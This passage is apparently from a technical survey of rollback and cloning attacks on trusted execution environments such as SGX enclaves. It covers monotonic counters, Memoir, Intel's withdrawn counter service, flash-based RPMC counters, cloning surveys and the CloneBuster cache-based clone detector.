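where *I* identifies the trinket and *K* is a key that the user cannot read. The signature covers all numbers above *c* up to and including *c′*. Since the counter never goes down, no two signatures with *c′* > *c* cover the same number, and so the trinket can never tie two messages to one number. If *c′* equals *c*, the counter stays where it is and the signature only reports its value. A user who puts a nonce in place of the message gets proof that the report is current.

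Levin and colleagues rebuilt A2M with two such counters. They stored each log entry and its signature on an ordinary disk. One counter marks the end of the log, and the other marks the point before which the owner has deleted entries. If someone asks for an entry outside this range, the trinket signs a statement that the entry is too old or does not exist yet.

A trinket would stop the bank overspending described above. The enclave first saves its file, then has the trinket sign a statement tying the file's hash to the number 42. It releases no payment until it has that signature. The host may hold two files numbered 42, but only one can have a signature for that number. After a restart, the enclave accepts only a file with a matching signature and the current number.

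A crash could still destroy the signature after the counter has risen, making the saved state unusable again. The trinket therefore keeps its latest signatures, perhaps ten, in its own permanent memory, and the host can fetch them after a power failure. Keeping one is enough if the software saves every signature before requesting the next. In case the trinket itself loses power, it stores each signature before raising the counter, and at startup it deletes any signature for a number the counter has not reached.

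Levin and colleagues argue that a much smaller device could not prevent equivocation. A device with fewer than log₂ *n* bits of memory has fewer than *n* possible states, so if it signs *n* messages, it must sign two of them in the same state. When it signs the later one, nothing in its memory reflects the earlier one, and a dishonest user can exploit this to get conflicting signatures. For a million messages, the minimum is 20 bits, the size of a counter that goes up to a million. The device also stores signatures, but only to recover from crashes.

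### Memoir: replaying the last request

The trinket method has a gap when an enclave uses it for sealed files. The enclave has to process a request before it has a new file to hash. The host can time this work and cut the power before the counter increases, as in the attack on ElephantDP, so that a password guess is never counted.

*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, considers a two-phase commit, a standard method for surviving crashes. The protected program would compute the new state and the answer, give both to the host in encrypted form, and reveal the answer once the host had committed to the new state. The paper rejects this method partly because the host could use the time taken or the size of the encrypted answer to decide whether to commit. In Memoir, the program instead commits to the request before processing it.

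Memoir, published in 2011, predates SGX and stores its protected value in the TPM's non-volatile memory. Instead of a count, this value is a hash of all requests so far. It starts at 0, and request *r*ₙ changes it to

$$H_n = \text{Hash}(H_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

where the two bars mean that one value follows the other. Every saved state includes the hash that belongs to it.

Before the program handles each request, the host writes the request to disk next to the current state. The program checks that the state's hash matches the one in the TPM, replaces the TPM's hash with the new one, and only then carries out the request. It returns the answer and the new state, which the host saves.

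If the power fails after the TPM's hash has changed but before the new state is on disk, the host still has the old state, whose hash is $H_{n-1}$, and the request. After the restart, the host supplies both to the program, which hashes them together, finds that the result matches the hash in the TPM, and runs the request again. If the host supplies a different request, the result does not match and the program rejects the request.

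Memoir cannot distinguish an accident from an attack either, but it makes the attack useless. A host that restores the balance of 300 after a payment of 100 to user 1 can only request the same payment again, which returns the enclave to a balance of 200. Whoever carries out the payments still has to recognise the repeated order as a duplicate.

This holds only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same state and request always give the same answer and new state. If the program used fresh randomness in each run, the host could rerun a request and average away the noise, as with the privacy budget, so a Memoir program generates its random numbers from a secret seed in the saved state. The host supplies the time as part of the request, with a signature from a trusted source if the time matters. Multithreaded programs are harder because their threads can interleave differently in each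 run, and Memoir did not support them.

A program that stays in memory between requests does not need to save its state after each one. Parno and colleagues suggest saving it after, say, every hundred requests. After a crash, the host supplies the last saved state and all later requests in order. The program hashes the requests one by one to check the whole list before replaying it.

Liu and colleagues classify Memoir as a save-first design and warn that such designs let a host replay an old state with the same counter value. The warning applies to a plain counter but not to Memoir, because different requests give different hashes. Parno and colleagues proved Memoir's protocols safe in 5,816 computer-checked steps. The proof covers the design but not the code that implements it.

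### How little the protected memory has to write

Memoir's basic version writes to the TPM's permanent memory at every request, and that memory is slow and wears out. A faster version, Memoir-Opt, keeps the running hash in a TPM register that loses its contents at every reboot. Software can change the register only by hashing another value into it. Just before the machine shuts down, a routine combines the register's value with the hash in permanent memory, so the TPM writes to that memory only twice per boot.

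A host could cut the power before the shutdown routine runs. The register would then return to zero, and permanent memory would still hold the hash from the last start-up, which matches an old state. Memoir-Opt prevents this with a guard bit in permanent memory. The program sets the bit at the first request after start-up, and the shutdown routine clears it. If the bit is set and the register is at zero, the routine did not run, and the program does not continue. The host could also try to refill the register by feeding it only the first few requests, so the program mixes a secret value into each one.

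An accidental power failure has the same effect as pulling the plug, so Memoir-Opt needs a backup power supply that gives the routine time to run. Without one, a power cut leaves the saved state unusable. Parno and colleagues suggested building the backup into the TPM itself, as a small fast memory with a capacitor that holds enough energy to copy the contents to permanent memory when the power goes out. *ICE* (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) describes a scheme for SGX with the same aim that does not need a write to secure permanent memory for every update.

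Without stored energy, the program has to change at least one bit of protected permanent memory at every update. If an update changed none and the power then failed, a host could supply the previous file and recreate exactly the situation before the update. The program would have to accept that file, because it would have to accept it after an honest crash at that earlier point.

*Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, showed that flipping one bit of permanent memory per update is enough to guarantee that a program either recovers its last stored state or stops when someone has tampered with it. A Gray code makes it possible to count this way because it orders bit patterns so that neighbours differ in one place. With three bits, the order is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Ordinary binary counting can flip several bits in one step, as when going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits of 0111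 to give 1000.

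## Intel's counter service, its withdrawal and what replaces it

All of these designs need protected memory that keeps its contents without power, which SGX does not provide. For a few years Intel supplied counters from another part of the computer through a service called SGX Platform Services, which also included a clock.

In a 2017 Intel white paper, *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, Cen and Zhang give the example of a media player for rented films. The player can seal its decryption keys to disk, but it also needs a clock to enforce an expiry date and a counter to limit the number of viewings.

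### How the service worked

Intel wrote a service enclave that ran on the main processor and kept counters for all the other enclaves on the machine. It relied on the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small separate computer in the chipset with its own firmware. The CSME stored one value for the service enclave in flash memory outside the processor. Matetic and colleagues report that the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) used the same flash memory.

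One value was enough because the service enclave arranged its counters in a hash tree, much like the virtual counters of Sarmenta and colleagues. The host's disk held the tree, and the CSME held the hash at its root. An increment took four steps:

1. The service enclave read the counter's entry and the hashes needed to recompute the root.
2. It compared the result with the root hash from the CSME.
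3. If the two matched, it raised the counter and computed a new root.
4. It sent the new root to the CSME for storage.

If the host restored an old copy of the tree, the comparison in step 2 failed.

Host software relayed all these messages, so the components had to authenticate each other. An application's enclave and the service enclave exchanged SGX reports, which showed that both were on the same chip, and agreed on a session key. The service enclave and the CSME paired once and kept a shared secret. Before pairing, the service enclave needed a certificate from an Intel server, which it got by attesting itself with an EPID signature.

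Each counter had a unique random-looking ID and an access rule based on a program's measurement, its signing key or both. Every instance of a program on the machine satisfied the same rule, so two clones could read and increment the same counter.

The service enclave deleted every counter if it lost its pairing with the CSME or found the tree corrupted. A host could therefore wipe the counters of all programs on the machine by damaging one file. Cen and Zhang advise developers to plan for a missing counter, but a program has no good way to respond. If it refuses to open its sealed state, the customer loses the data. If it creates a new counter and carries on, a host can delete the counters and then supply an old copy of the state.

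The clock gave the number of seconds since a reference point, not the date. Each reading came with a value that changed if the clock had been reset or the service enclave had paired with a different CSME. On Intel's forum, a developer posting as SunnySun asked whether the host could distort the time by delaying the reply. Intel's support agent recommended checking whether that value had changed between two readings, which detects a change of clock but not a delayed reply.

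### Slow counters and worn-out flash

Matetic and colleagues measured the counter service on several machines. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the model, and reading one took 60 to 140 milliseconds. A bank that raised the counter before each payment could make 4 to 12 payments a second. Read time matters less, because the basic algorithm reads the counter only after a restart.

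The memory also wore out. After about 1.05 million writes it became unusable, so its lifetime depends only on the average time between updates:

$$\text{lifetime} = 1{,}050{,}000 \times \text{time between updates}$$

| Time between updates | Time until the memory wears out |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 23 hours |
| 250 milliseconds | 3 days |
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 2 years |
| 1 hour | 120 years |

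At one update every 250 milliseconds, 1.05 million writes last about three days, and at one a minute they last about two years. All the programs on a machine shared the same 1.05 million writes, because every increment of any counter changed the root hash. Sixty programs that each updated their state once an hour would therefore use them up in about two years.

Intel tried to prevent this by limiting the rate of updates. According to the documentation for *SgxMonotonicCounter*, a component for writing enclaves in Rust, a program that exceeds the limit may get only a "busy" error for several minutes. A program with frequent updates would either wear out the memory or reach the limit first.

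The CSME can also run small signed applets. Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, a guide for applet developers, states that an applet may raise or reset its counter 100 times before it has to wait for a reboot or for 24 hours to pass. At 100 writes a day, 1.05 million writes would last almost 29 years.

Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery that preserves the BIOS settings, deleted every counter, so a program could lose its saved state through ordinary maintenance. After a reinstallation, the counter service did not work unless the software connected to an Intel server.

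### The withdrawal from Linux

Intel's counter service was never available on servers. Intel's support page on the service enclave, last reviewed in August 2021, says that server hardware does not provide this enclave. An Intel support agent explained on the company's forum that few server platforms, if any, contain a CSME. Cloud customers, who may not trust the company hosting them, therefore could not use Intel's counters even when PC owners could.

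Intel then withdrew the service from Linux PCs too. Version 2.7.100 of the Linux platform software dropped the service enclaves, so calls to the service returned an "unavailable" error, according to Intel's release notes of January 2020. Version 2.8 of the software development kit (SDK), the package of tools for writing enclaves, then dropped the files that programs needed to request counters or trusted time, according to the version history in Intel's SDK release notes of April 2026. A developer posting on the forum as Mohit Kumar Jangid also dated the removal to SDK 2.8. Intel's support page gives version 2.9, but the history's entry for 2.9 lists only bug fixes and a response to a security flaw.

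The support page also says that Intel kept the service on Windows 10, but the support agent in Jangid's thread wrote that Intel no longer supported it on any platform. The support page is probably more reliable, because the same agent told SunnySun that Windows still had the service.

The agent also gave the two developers different reasons for the withdrawal. The agent told Jangid that Intel had dropped the service everywhere because servers, the biggest market for SGX, lacked a CSME. When Jangid asked, the agent confirmed that this was a market decision and not a response to security concerns. The agent told SunnySun that PC makers have to accept a licence to support the service. They can do so for Windows machines, which ship with the operating system installed, but not for Linux that a customer installs later.

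Only the licence explains why Windows kept the service and Linux lost it, since the market explanation applies equally to both. Neither answer mentions the slow increments, the wear or the lost counters, so there is no evidence that these problems led to the withdrawal. When SunnySun asked whether servers might get counters in future, the agent replied, "We cannot comment on future roadmaps."

### What is left on Windows in 2026

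The Windows service is close to its end. In the August 2026 release notes for its Windows attestation software, Intel said it expects to stop updating the Windows versions of the SGX SDK and platform software by the end of 2026, with the final release in the second half of the year. The Linux versions are unaffected. Intel has also dropped SGX from desktop processors, so only older PCs have both SGX and a CSME.

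Remote customers have already lost their way of checking the counter service. They used to send details of the service enclave and the CSME to Intel's attestation service for EPID, which reported whether both were genuine and up to date. Intel closed the attestation service on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. A PC paired before then may still have working counters, because pairing happens only once. It is less clear whether a newly installed PC could still obtain the certificate it needs for pairing.

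### A TPM behind the host

Intel's support note on alternatives points developers to the TPM for counters. The enclave asks the untrusted part of the application to contact the TPM and return the answer. The agent in Jangid's thread confirmed that SGX never had a secure path to a TPM, so the protection has to come from cryptography.

A nonce and a signature from the TPM stop the host from replaying an old answer, but the enclave must also check which TPM is answering. Suppose the bank's counter is at 43 and the host has an old file with the number 41. If the enclave accepts any genuine TPM, the host can raise a second TPM's counter to 41 and connect the enclave to that one. The enclave can prevent this by sealing the first TPM's public key together with the balance, and then accepting only signatures from that TPM, whose counter is at 43. However, if the TPM fails or the enclave moves to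 another machine, the saved state becomes unusable unless the developer has provided a way to transfer it.

A TPM does not solve the performance problem. Liu and colleagues report that SGX counters, TPM counters and the TPM's general permanent memory all have delays of perhaps tens of milliseconds and allow a limited number of writes.

The TPM may not be a separate device from the CSME. In a forum thread about the security of SGX counters, a developer signing as Dr. Greg proposed the TPM as a replacement for the CSME, but pointed out that Intel's own firmware TPM is a program running on the CSME. On a machine that uses this firmware TPM, a developer who moves from SGX counters to the TPM still has to trust the CSME.

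### Counters in the flash chip

Firmware TPMs also have a rollback problem. They run in a security processor inside the main chip, and on most modern PCs they have replaced the separate TPM chip, according to *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026). Those from AMD, Intel and Microsoft have no permanent memory, so they encrypt their state and keep it in the flash chip that holds the computer's firmware. Someone with access to that chip could save the encrypted state, let the TPM's counter rise and then put the old state back, as they could with an enclave's sealed file.

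Newer flash chips have a feature to prevent this, the Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC). Intel described it in 2013, and the standards body JEDEC adopted it in 2021. The flash chip keeps several counters, and the processor's storage controller can use one to check that the TPM state is the latest. Each counter has a secret root key that can normally be set only once. At the start of a session, the controller and the flash chip derive a temporary key from the root key and use it to authenticate the messages that follow.

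To raise a counter, the controller sends the counter's current value with an authentication code. A request to raise the counter from 41 contains the number 41, so the flash chip rejects a replay of that request once the counter has reached 42. To read the counter, the controller sends a 12-byte tag as a nonce. The flash chip returns the tag and the counter's value with an authentication code over both.

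Werling and colleagues found that laptops now on sale use RPMC to protect TPM state and security settings. They also found ways for an attacker with physical access to defeat this protection. Two AMD desktops without RPMC flash seemed to have no rollback protection, because restoring an old image of the flash chip reset the TPM's count of wrong guesses.

eMMC, a kind of flash storage common in phones and small computers, has a related feature called the Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB), a region that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them. According to Intel's guide for applet developers, RPMB protects an applet's counter on machines that start from eMMC, with or without a coin battery. On machines that start from the older kind of firmware flash, the protection needs the battery, and clearing the BIOS settings resets the counter to zero. A reset can be worse than a deletion,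 because an attacker may be able to raise the counter again until it matches an old file.

An enclave's developer normally cannot use either feature directly, because the computer's firmware holds the key. The developer benefits only if the machine has a firmware TPM that uses one of them, and needs to check whether it does.

### Virtual TPMs and remote services

On a rented machine, the TPM is often virtual, meaning the cloud provider supplies a program that imitates the chip. A virtual TPM protects an enclave from the customer's own administrators and from intruders in the rented machine, but not from the provider if the provider's hypervisor runs it, because the hypervisor can save the virtual TPM's state and restore it later. Running the virtual TPM in protected memory hides its keys from the provider. But if its permanent state is stored on the provider's disk, the virtual TPM itself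 needs a counter to detect when the provider has restored an old copy.

The remaining option is to keep the number on a computer that the host does not control. According to Intel's support note, some cloud providers take trusted time from a remote source. In Jangid's thread, the agent suggested that an enclave could open an encrypted connection to a trusted time server, and quoted a developer who said the same mechanism could supply a counter.

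A time server alone cannot replace Intel's counter service, because it keeps no record of any enclave's updates. A remote counter service has to store a number for each program and raise it at every update. Its operator also needs backups in case a machine fails, and must ensure that restoring an old backup does not restore an old number.

### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines also have no hardware counters or other local hardware support for freshness, according to *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protected storage for these machines. Earlier researchers connected them to SGX counters instead, but *CVM-STORE* rejects this approach because each operation takes 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters wear out within days.

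According to *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on trusted time for enclaves, Intel TDX detects when the hypervisor has shifted a virtual machine's processor clock and raises an error when the machine resumes. AMD's SEV-SNP has an option that keeps the clock rising steadily whatever the hypervisor does. A confidential virtual machine can therefore measure how long it has been running, but it still cannot verify that its disk is up to date. By contrast, an SGX enclave on a Linux server cannot measure its running time with Intel's functions.

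CVM-STORE keeps its counters in a trusted service outside the virtual machine. Existing services take 1 to 76 milliseconds to increment a counter, and waiting that long after every write would slow a busy program. CVM-STORE therefore lets many writes share one counter update. The developer chooses the interval between updates, and Sommer and colleagues tested intervals from 1 to 281 milliseconds. With large files, the protected system wrote data within about 1 percent of the disk's raw speed and read it within 1 to 19 percent.

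When several payments share one counter update, the host can use a crash to return the program to the last state the counter covers. If the counter advances every 100 milliseconds and the bank confirms ten payments between updates, a well-timed power cut erases all ten from the balance. The bank can prevent this by delaying each confirmation until the counter has advanced. Customers would then wait up to 100 milliseconds longer, plus the time for the update itself, but the bank could still process as many payments per second.

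The outside service must also identify the virtual machine whose counter it is raising. Sommer and colleagues warn that an attacker could otherwise attach a valid counter to the wrong virtual machine, or load saved state into a modified one. In CVM-STORE, a virtual machine must therefore attest itself before it receives its storage keys and counter values, which takes about 188 milliseconds. Because the machine cannot open its disk until it has contacted the service, the service can record every start that leads to a readable disk, although the record does not show which machines are still running. An SGX enclave, by contrast, can compute its sealing key without contacting anyone, so a host can start a second copy unobserved.

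## Cloning that counters do not stop, and how many systems allow it

A counter can show that a saved file is the latest one, but not how many enclaves have opened it. The basic algorithm checks the file's number only after a restart, so instances that start from the same file can diverge afterwards.

Suppose two instances of the bank's program, A and B, have both opened file 41, which records a balance of 300. The host asks A to pay 300 to user 1. A raises the counter to 42, seals a balance of 0 with that number and pays. The host then asks B to pay 300 to user 2. B still has a balance of 300 in memory, so it raises the counter to 43, seals a balance of 0 with that number and pays too. The bank has paid out 600 from a balance of 300. The counter has never gone down, and the latest file matches it.

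### Two records with the same number

BI-SGX, an open-source service for bioinformatics, lets researchers analyse confidential data without seeing them. A data owner sends an encrypted item to an enclave, which seals it and passes it to a database outside the enclave. The database stores the item under an index number. A researcher later sends the enclave an index and a function to compute, and receives only the result.

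In the original version, the database chose the index after the enclave had sealed the data. A host could therefore answer a request for item 12 with item 30, and the enclave could not detect the substitution. Jangid and colleagues found this flaw with an automated prover and proposed that the enclave take the index from a monotonic counter and seal it with the data. Briongos, Soriente and colleagues implemented this repair and defeated it with two instances, E and E′. In this example, the counter starts at 41.

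| Step | Instance E | Instance E′ | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives item *d* | Receives item *d′* | 41 |
| 2 | Raises the counter, and the host pauses it | Waits | 42 |
| 3 | Waits | Raises the counter | 43 |
| 4 | Reads 43 | Reads 43 | 43 |
| 5 | Seals *d* with the number 43 | Seals *d′* with the number 43 | 43 |

Whatever the counter's starting value MC, both instances read MC + 2. The host then has two valid records with the same index and can choose between them at each request, so two users who run the same analysis on item 43 may get results from different data. The researchers synchronised the instances by hand, but an attacker could use SGX-Step, a tool that runs an enclave one instruction at a time. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to account for cloning in later releases.

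The attack works because raising the counter and reading it are separate steps. If the increment returned the new value, E would get 42 and E′ would get 43, and the records would have different numbers. That change would not help the bank, because A and B already used different numbers when they paid out 600.

### A survey of 72 applications

The 2023 paper that describes this attack also reported how many published SGX applications have the same weakness. Briongos and colleagues described the survey more fully in January 2026. They took the applications from two public lists of SGX projects, leaving out libraries, frameworks and projects without design documents. For each application, they studied the published design, checked whether the program sealed its state, and looked for a way to exploit old files or extra instances. They did not count attacks that only stop the service.

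Of the 72 applications studied, 14 (about 20 percent) were vulnerable to cloning. The table groups these 14 by function and by protection against rollback.

| Type of application | Open to cloning | Also open to rollback | Counter prevents rollback | No sealed state to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases that lose their state at shutdown | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Programs that seal their state | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
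| Proxies that hide who sent a request | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The seven applications in the last column would pass any rollback test because they have no old file for a host to restore. Developers who think forking requires stale files would probably consider them safe.

Counters protected 16 of the 72 applications from rollback, but three of those (BI-SGX, NeXUS and ShieldStore) were still open to cloning. For ten others, the survey found no attack that cloning would help. The remaining three relied on a trusted outside party as well as a counter. A counter is therefore enough for many programs, but only because of what those programs do.

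Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 (64.3 percent) open to cloning. Briongos and colleagues attribute this to databases holding a lot of state and typically using a counter against rollback, which leaves an attacker to use cloning to show two users different data. This explanation fits only two of the nine databases in their results. Five others never save the state that an attacker would roll back, and the last two have no protection against either attack.

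The 20 percent figure describes two lists of mostly academic projects, not the enclaves that companies run today. The lists had 148 projects in the relevant categories, and 55 lacked proper design documents. Of the 72 applications the survey analysed, 42 had no complete public code, so those verdicts rest largely on their designers' descriptions. Some verdicts may be too generous. The survey lists Phala, a blockchain platform, as safe from cloning because it relies on a ledger, but several of the same researchers later forked it.

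### What a host gains from the extra instances

Aria, one of the five databases that lose their state at shutdown, stores values under keys. It gives each entry a counter, arranges the counters in a hash tree and keeps the top hash in the enclave's memory. This stops the host from replacing an entry with an older version while the enclave is running. However, each instance has its own counters and tree. If the host connects two clients to different instances, each client can attest its instance and store a new address for the same customer. The first client will then keep reading the address it wrote, even though the second client's is newer. Clients could detect this by comparing what they have read, but they would have to trust one another.

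BI-SGX belongs to the second group, the programs that seal their state. Instances of such a program can start from shared data and then produce several valid files for the same counter value. At the next restart, the host chooses which file to supply, which has the effect of a rollback even though the counter prevents an ordinary one.

The third kind of attack works on PrivaTube, a video service in which users who have watched part of a film can pass it on to others. Each user's machine runs a proxy enclave that decrypts requests and fetches the right segments. The machine's owner can see which segments the enclave fetches but not who asked for them, provided that several viewers are using it at once. A dishonest owner can therefore start a separate enclave for each viewer and learn what that viewer is watching from the segments it fetches. Every viewer still gets the right film. Briongos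 and colleagues warn that the same attack would weaken Prochlo, a system that shuffles users' reports in an enclave to make statistics anonymous. If one instance shuffles reports from 1,000 people, each report could come from any of them, but if the reports are split among 100 instances, each could come from only about ten people.

No application in this third group has a wrong balance or an outdated record, so a counter has nothing to check. Even a strict limit of one instance would not fully protect the viewers, because the host could admit them one at a time. The viewers would wait longer, but they might assume the server was busy.

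### Forks on blockchain platforms

A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers that agree on the order of its entries. All of these computers can usually read the entries, so some platforms process confidential transactions in enclaves. The ledger could also give the enclaves a history that no single host can rewrite.

In *The Forking Way*, a study from 2025, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues examined 29 such systems to find out whether this works in practice. They found four defences in use, and no agreement among developers on how to combine enclaves with a ledger:

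- Some enclaves keep no state between runs, so a host cannot roll them back.
- Others create a new identity at each start, so that outsiders can tell instances apart.
- A few systems admit only a fixed group of clients, who compare what they have seen.
- Many tie the enclave's state to the ledger, for example by replaying all past transactions or storing a hash of each new state there.

Each defence leaves gaps. An enclave without state can still be cloned, and if its computation involves chance, a host can run it many times and pass on only the result that suits its operator best. FastKitten, which earlier researchers had described as safe from forking by rollback, turned out to be vulnerable to forking by cloning. Tying state to the ledger works only if the enclave receives the ledger's full and current history, and the enclave depends on the host to deliver it.

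Wilde and colleagues forked the production platforms Ten, Phala and the Secret Network in a test environment. Ten processes transactions in batches, called rollups, and records them on another blockchain. Operators compete to propose the next rollup, and the winner is supposed to be chosen fairly at random. An operator who clones the enclave gets extra chances to win.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that ten operators each run one enclave, that each enclave draws a random number, and that the best draw wins. An honest operator wins one time in ten. If one operator runs *k* instances and submits only their best draw, that operator's chance of winning is

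$$P = \frac{k}{k + 9}$$

With ten instances, this is 53 percent. Every instance runs the correct code on current data, and the other operators receive the one valid draw they expect from each competitor.

A lottery of this kind does not need to count instances if it can make extra ones useless. Under Kaptchuk and colleagues' remedy for replays, each operator would register one secret key, and the enclave would compute its draw from that key and the round number. All the operator's clones would then produce the same draw.

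On Phala and the Secret Network, the attack affects clients who query a contract (a program that runs on the platform). The host cuts a clone off from the blockchain and directs clients to it. The clone keeps answering queries from the data it had when it was cut off.

Wilde and colleagues reported the problem to the three developers in July 2024. One of them, Ten, acknowledged it that month, and the other two did so in April 2025. Phala's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025) rates it as low severity and says that it affects only an older product. Phala points out that its standard software for developers checks whether an enclave is up to date when a client first connects, and that enclaves sign each response together with a nonce from the client. The nonce argument is weak because a nonce proves only that the enclave produced the response after the client asked. An isolated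 clone can sign a new response containing old data.

Phala also promised to add the block height or a timestamp to every response, which is a better remedy. The block height is the number of blocks the enclave has processed. A client who learns the current height from another source can tell how far behind the enclave is. A timestamp would help only if it showed how old the data was, rather than when the enclave sent the response.

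Ruhr University Bochum's *When trust becomes a vulnerability* reports that one of the three developers has closed the gap and the other two are still working on it, but does not name them. Phala (2025) announced on 30 September that it was shutting down all its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's equivalent for graphics processors. It did so because of a physical attack on SGX, not cloning. The move does not by itself prevent cloning, since a host can also start a confidential virtual machine twice.

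### Instance identifiers in every message

An enclave cannot detect a clone from its own random identifier, but other parties can if every message contains that identifier. If each Aria enclave signed its messages with a key that it created and attested at start-up, the two clients would receive messages signed with different keys. They would discover the fork only when they compared those keys.

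A more reliable approach is to have the recipients agree on one valid identifier for each machine. *Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) applies this to replicas, which are machines that vote on the order of transactions. Each replica has an enclave that casts its votes. If a dishonest replica could clone its enclave, it could vote twice or send different votes to different recipients.

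In their system, an enclave creates a new nonce each time it starts and uses it to ask to join the group. The replicas vote on this request as they would on any transaction. If one replica sends several requests for the same period, the group accepts only the first. The new instance becomes active at the start of the next period, and from then on the others count that replica's votes only if they carry the new nonce. An instance the host restarts from an old file also has a new nonce, so it must apply before it can vote.

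The group needs 2*F* + 1 replicas to tolerate *F* faulty ones, where *F* includes both dishonest replicas and those whose enclaves have crashed. Five replicas can therefore tolerate one of each. In tests on Amazon's servers in several regions, the system processed up to 41 percent more transactions than existing protocols, with delays up to 29 percent shorter.

Identifiers work across any number of machines because the recipients of the messages check them, but they do not reveal an instance that sends no messages. A host could run a hundred clones of its voting enclave and let only one send messages. The group would count that clone's votes and not detect the other 99, which could still do any work that does not require a vote.

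### Raising the counter at start-up

A program can also use its counter to make older instances stop. At start-up and at each update, it increments the counter, checks that the new value is exactly one higher than the last value it knew, and seals its state with the new value. Before every output, including replies to requests that don't change its state, it reads the counter again and stops if the value has changed.

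Suppose instance A opens file 41, raises the counter to 42 and seals its state with that number. The host then starts B from file 42, and B raises the counter to 43. When A next tries to pay a customer or report a balance, it reads 43 from the counter instead of 42 and stops. If A and B both open file 41 before either has raised the counter, the first to raise it gets 42 and continues. The second gets 43 and stops, because the result should have been 42.

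The program has to check that the counter rose by exactly one. If each instance instead stored whatever value it read after raising the counter, the BI-SGX attack would work again, because both would store 43 and neither would later detect a change.

The host can pause A just after A successfully reads the counter, start B, and then let A send its answer. That answer was correct when A read the counter, so the client is no worse off than with a slow connection. A also cannot create a second history this way, because every update must first raise the counter.

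With the extra checks, a program could produce only 7 to 17 outputs a second at the speed of Intel's counters. The checks can also lead to data loss. When two instances start from the same file, the second can leave the counter at 43 while the newest file is numbered 42. The crash problem described earlier also applies at every start.

This method limits which instance can produce output, but not how many instances run. An older instance keeps computing until its next check, so one with a week-long task may run for a week after the host has started its successor. The method also covers only instances that use the same counter. Intel's counters belonged to one PC, so an instance on another PC would use a different counter and would not affect the first. A remote counter would cover all the machines that depend on it.

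### Reserving every counter on the machine

Proof of Luck is a blockchain protocol that also chooses who adds the next block by a random draw in an enclave. According to Briongos and colleagues, its enclave reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts, leaving none for a second instance, which therefore cannot start. Their survey classifies Proof of Luck as safe from cloning, but the method is cruder because it prevents all other programs on the machine from using counters.

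The reservation is only as reliable as the counter service. A host could damage the data stored by Intel's service and free the counters for a second instance, so the first instance would have to keep checking that its counters still existed. The reservation also has no effect beyond one machine. That is enough for a lottery with one draw per machine, but it would not stop the owner of a hundred PCs from running a hundred instances.

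### Detecting a clone through the processor's cache

Briongos, Soriente and colleagues designed CloneBuster, which works without a counter or an outside party. It uses the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor that holds recently used data and that all programs on the processor share. The cache is divided into many sets, each with room for a fixed number of data blocks (16 on the test machine). When a set is full, new data replace old data.

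An enclave with CloneBuster fills 12 of the 16 places in certain cache sets with its own data, then repeatedly reads the data and times each read. A fast read means the data are still in the cache, and a slow one means something has pushed them out. A second instance of the same program uses the same sets. Together the two need 24 places but have only 16, so they keep pushing out each other's data, and both record many slow reads.

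The host must not be able to place the two instances in different sets. The enclave controls six of the ten memory address bits that determine the set, and the operating system controls the other four, so it can choose among 16 sets whatever the enclave picks. CloneBuster therefore monitors all 16. Its designers used an automated solver to show that if it monitored fewer, the host could arrange memory so that the clones never shared a set.

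Pausing one instance while the other runs does not hide the two instances either, because the cache keeps its contents. In the attack on BI-SGX, E would resume after its pause, find that its data had disappeared and refuse to seal anything. The host could trigger a false alarm by filling the cache sets with other data, but this would only stop the program, which the host can do anyway.

Briongos, Soriente and colleagues rate CloneBuster by its F1 score, which combines missed clones and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. With 12 places per set, it scored 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 next to a memory-intensive video encoder. CloneBuster added about 800 lines of code to the enclave and slowed BI-SGX by about 4 percent.

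A detector with high scores can still raise many false alarms if it runs all the time. With 256 readings per decision, CloneBuster takes about 31 microseconds to decide, and on an idle machine it wrongly reported a clone in 0.3 percent of decisions. If it ran without a break, it would make some 32,000 decisions a second, and about a hundred of them would be false alarms. Its designers intend it for short critical steps, such as the moment between raising a counter and sealing a file. For continuous use, a program could wait for several alarms in a row, but other software that fills the cache for a while might cause those too.

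CloneBuster can also enforce an instance cap above one. To allow *N* instances on a processor with *W* places per set, each instance fills *m* places, where

$$\frac{W}{N+1} < m \le \frac{W}{N}$$

With 16 places and a cap of two, *m* can be 6. Two instances then need 12 places and do not disturb each other, but a third raises the total to 18, more than the 16 available. The designers tested caps from two to five. The lowest F1 score was 0.917, for a cap of four with the video encoder running and a short series of readings. Some caps are impossible, such as *N* = 7, for which no whole number *m* satisfies the condition. The number of processor cores also limits the cap, since each instance needs a core for a thread that serves as its clock.

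Older SGX enclaves have no precise timer, so CloneBuster measures time with a thread that does nothing but count. If the host slows this thread down, slow readings can look fast and a clone may escape detection. The designers suggest raising an alarm whenever the count looks abnormal, but their version does not. They also leave open whether a host could avoid detection by interrupting the instances only occasionally. CloneBuster also depends on correct information about the processor, which a dishonest cloud company could falsify. Its designers therefore offer it as a defence against intruders who have taken over the operating system, not against the company itself.

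CloneBuster also has a gap when programs are upgraded, because it looks only for instances of exactly the same program. If a program seals its files to MRSIGNER, the host may be able to give the same file to an older version and a newer one and run both. An older version without the detector would not fill the cache sets, so the newer one would not detect it.

CloneBuster relies on clones sharing a cache, so it cannot detect clones on different machines. It may also miss clones on different processors in the same server, because each processor has its own cache and the clones would probably not push out each other's data. A sealed file still ties some programs to one machine. But if a program fetches its data from a provider instead, a host with a thousand machines could run a thousand instances, even with CloneBuster set to allow only one.

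## ROTE: counters kept by a group of machines

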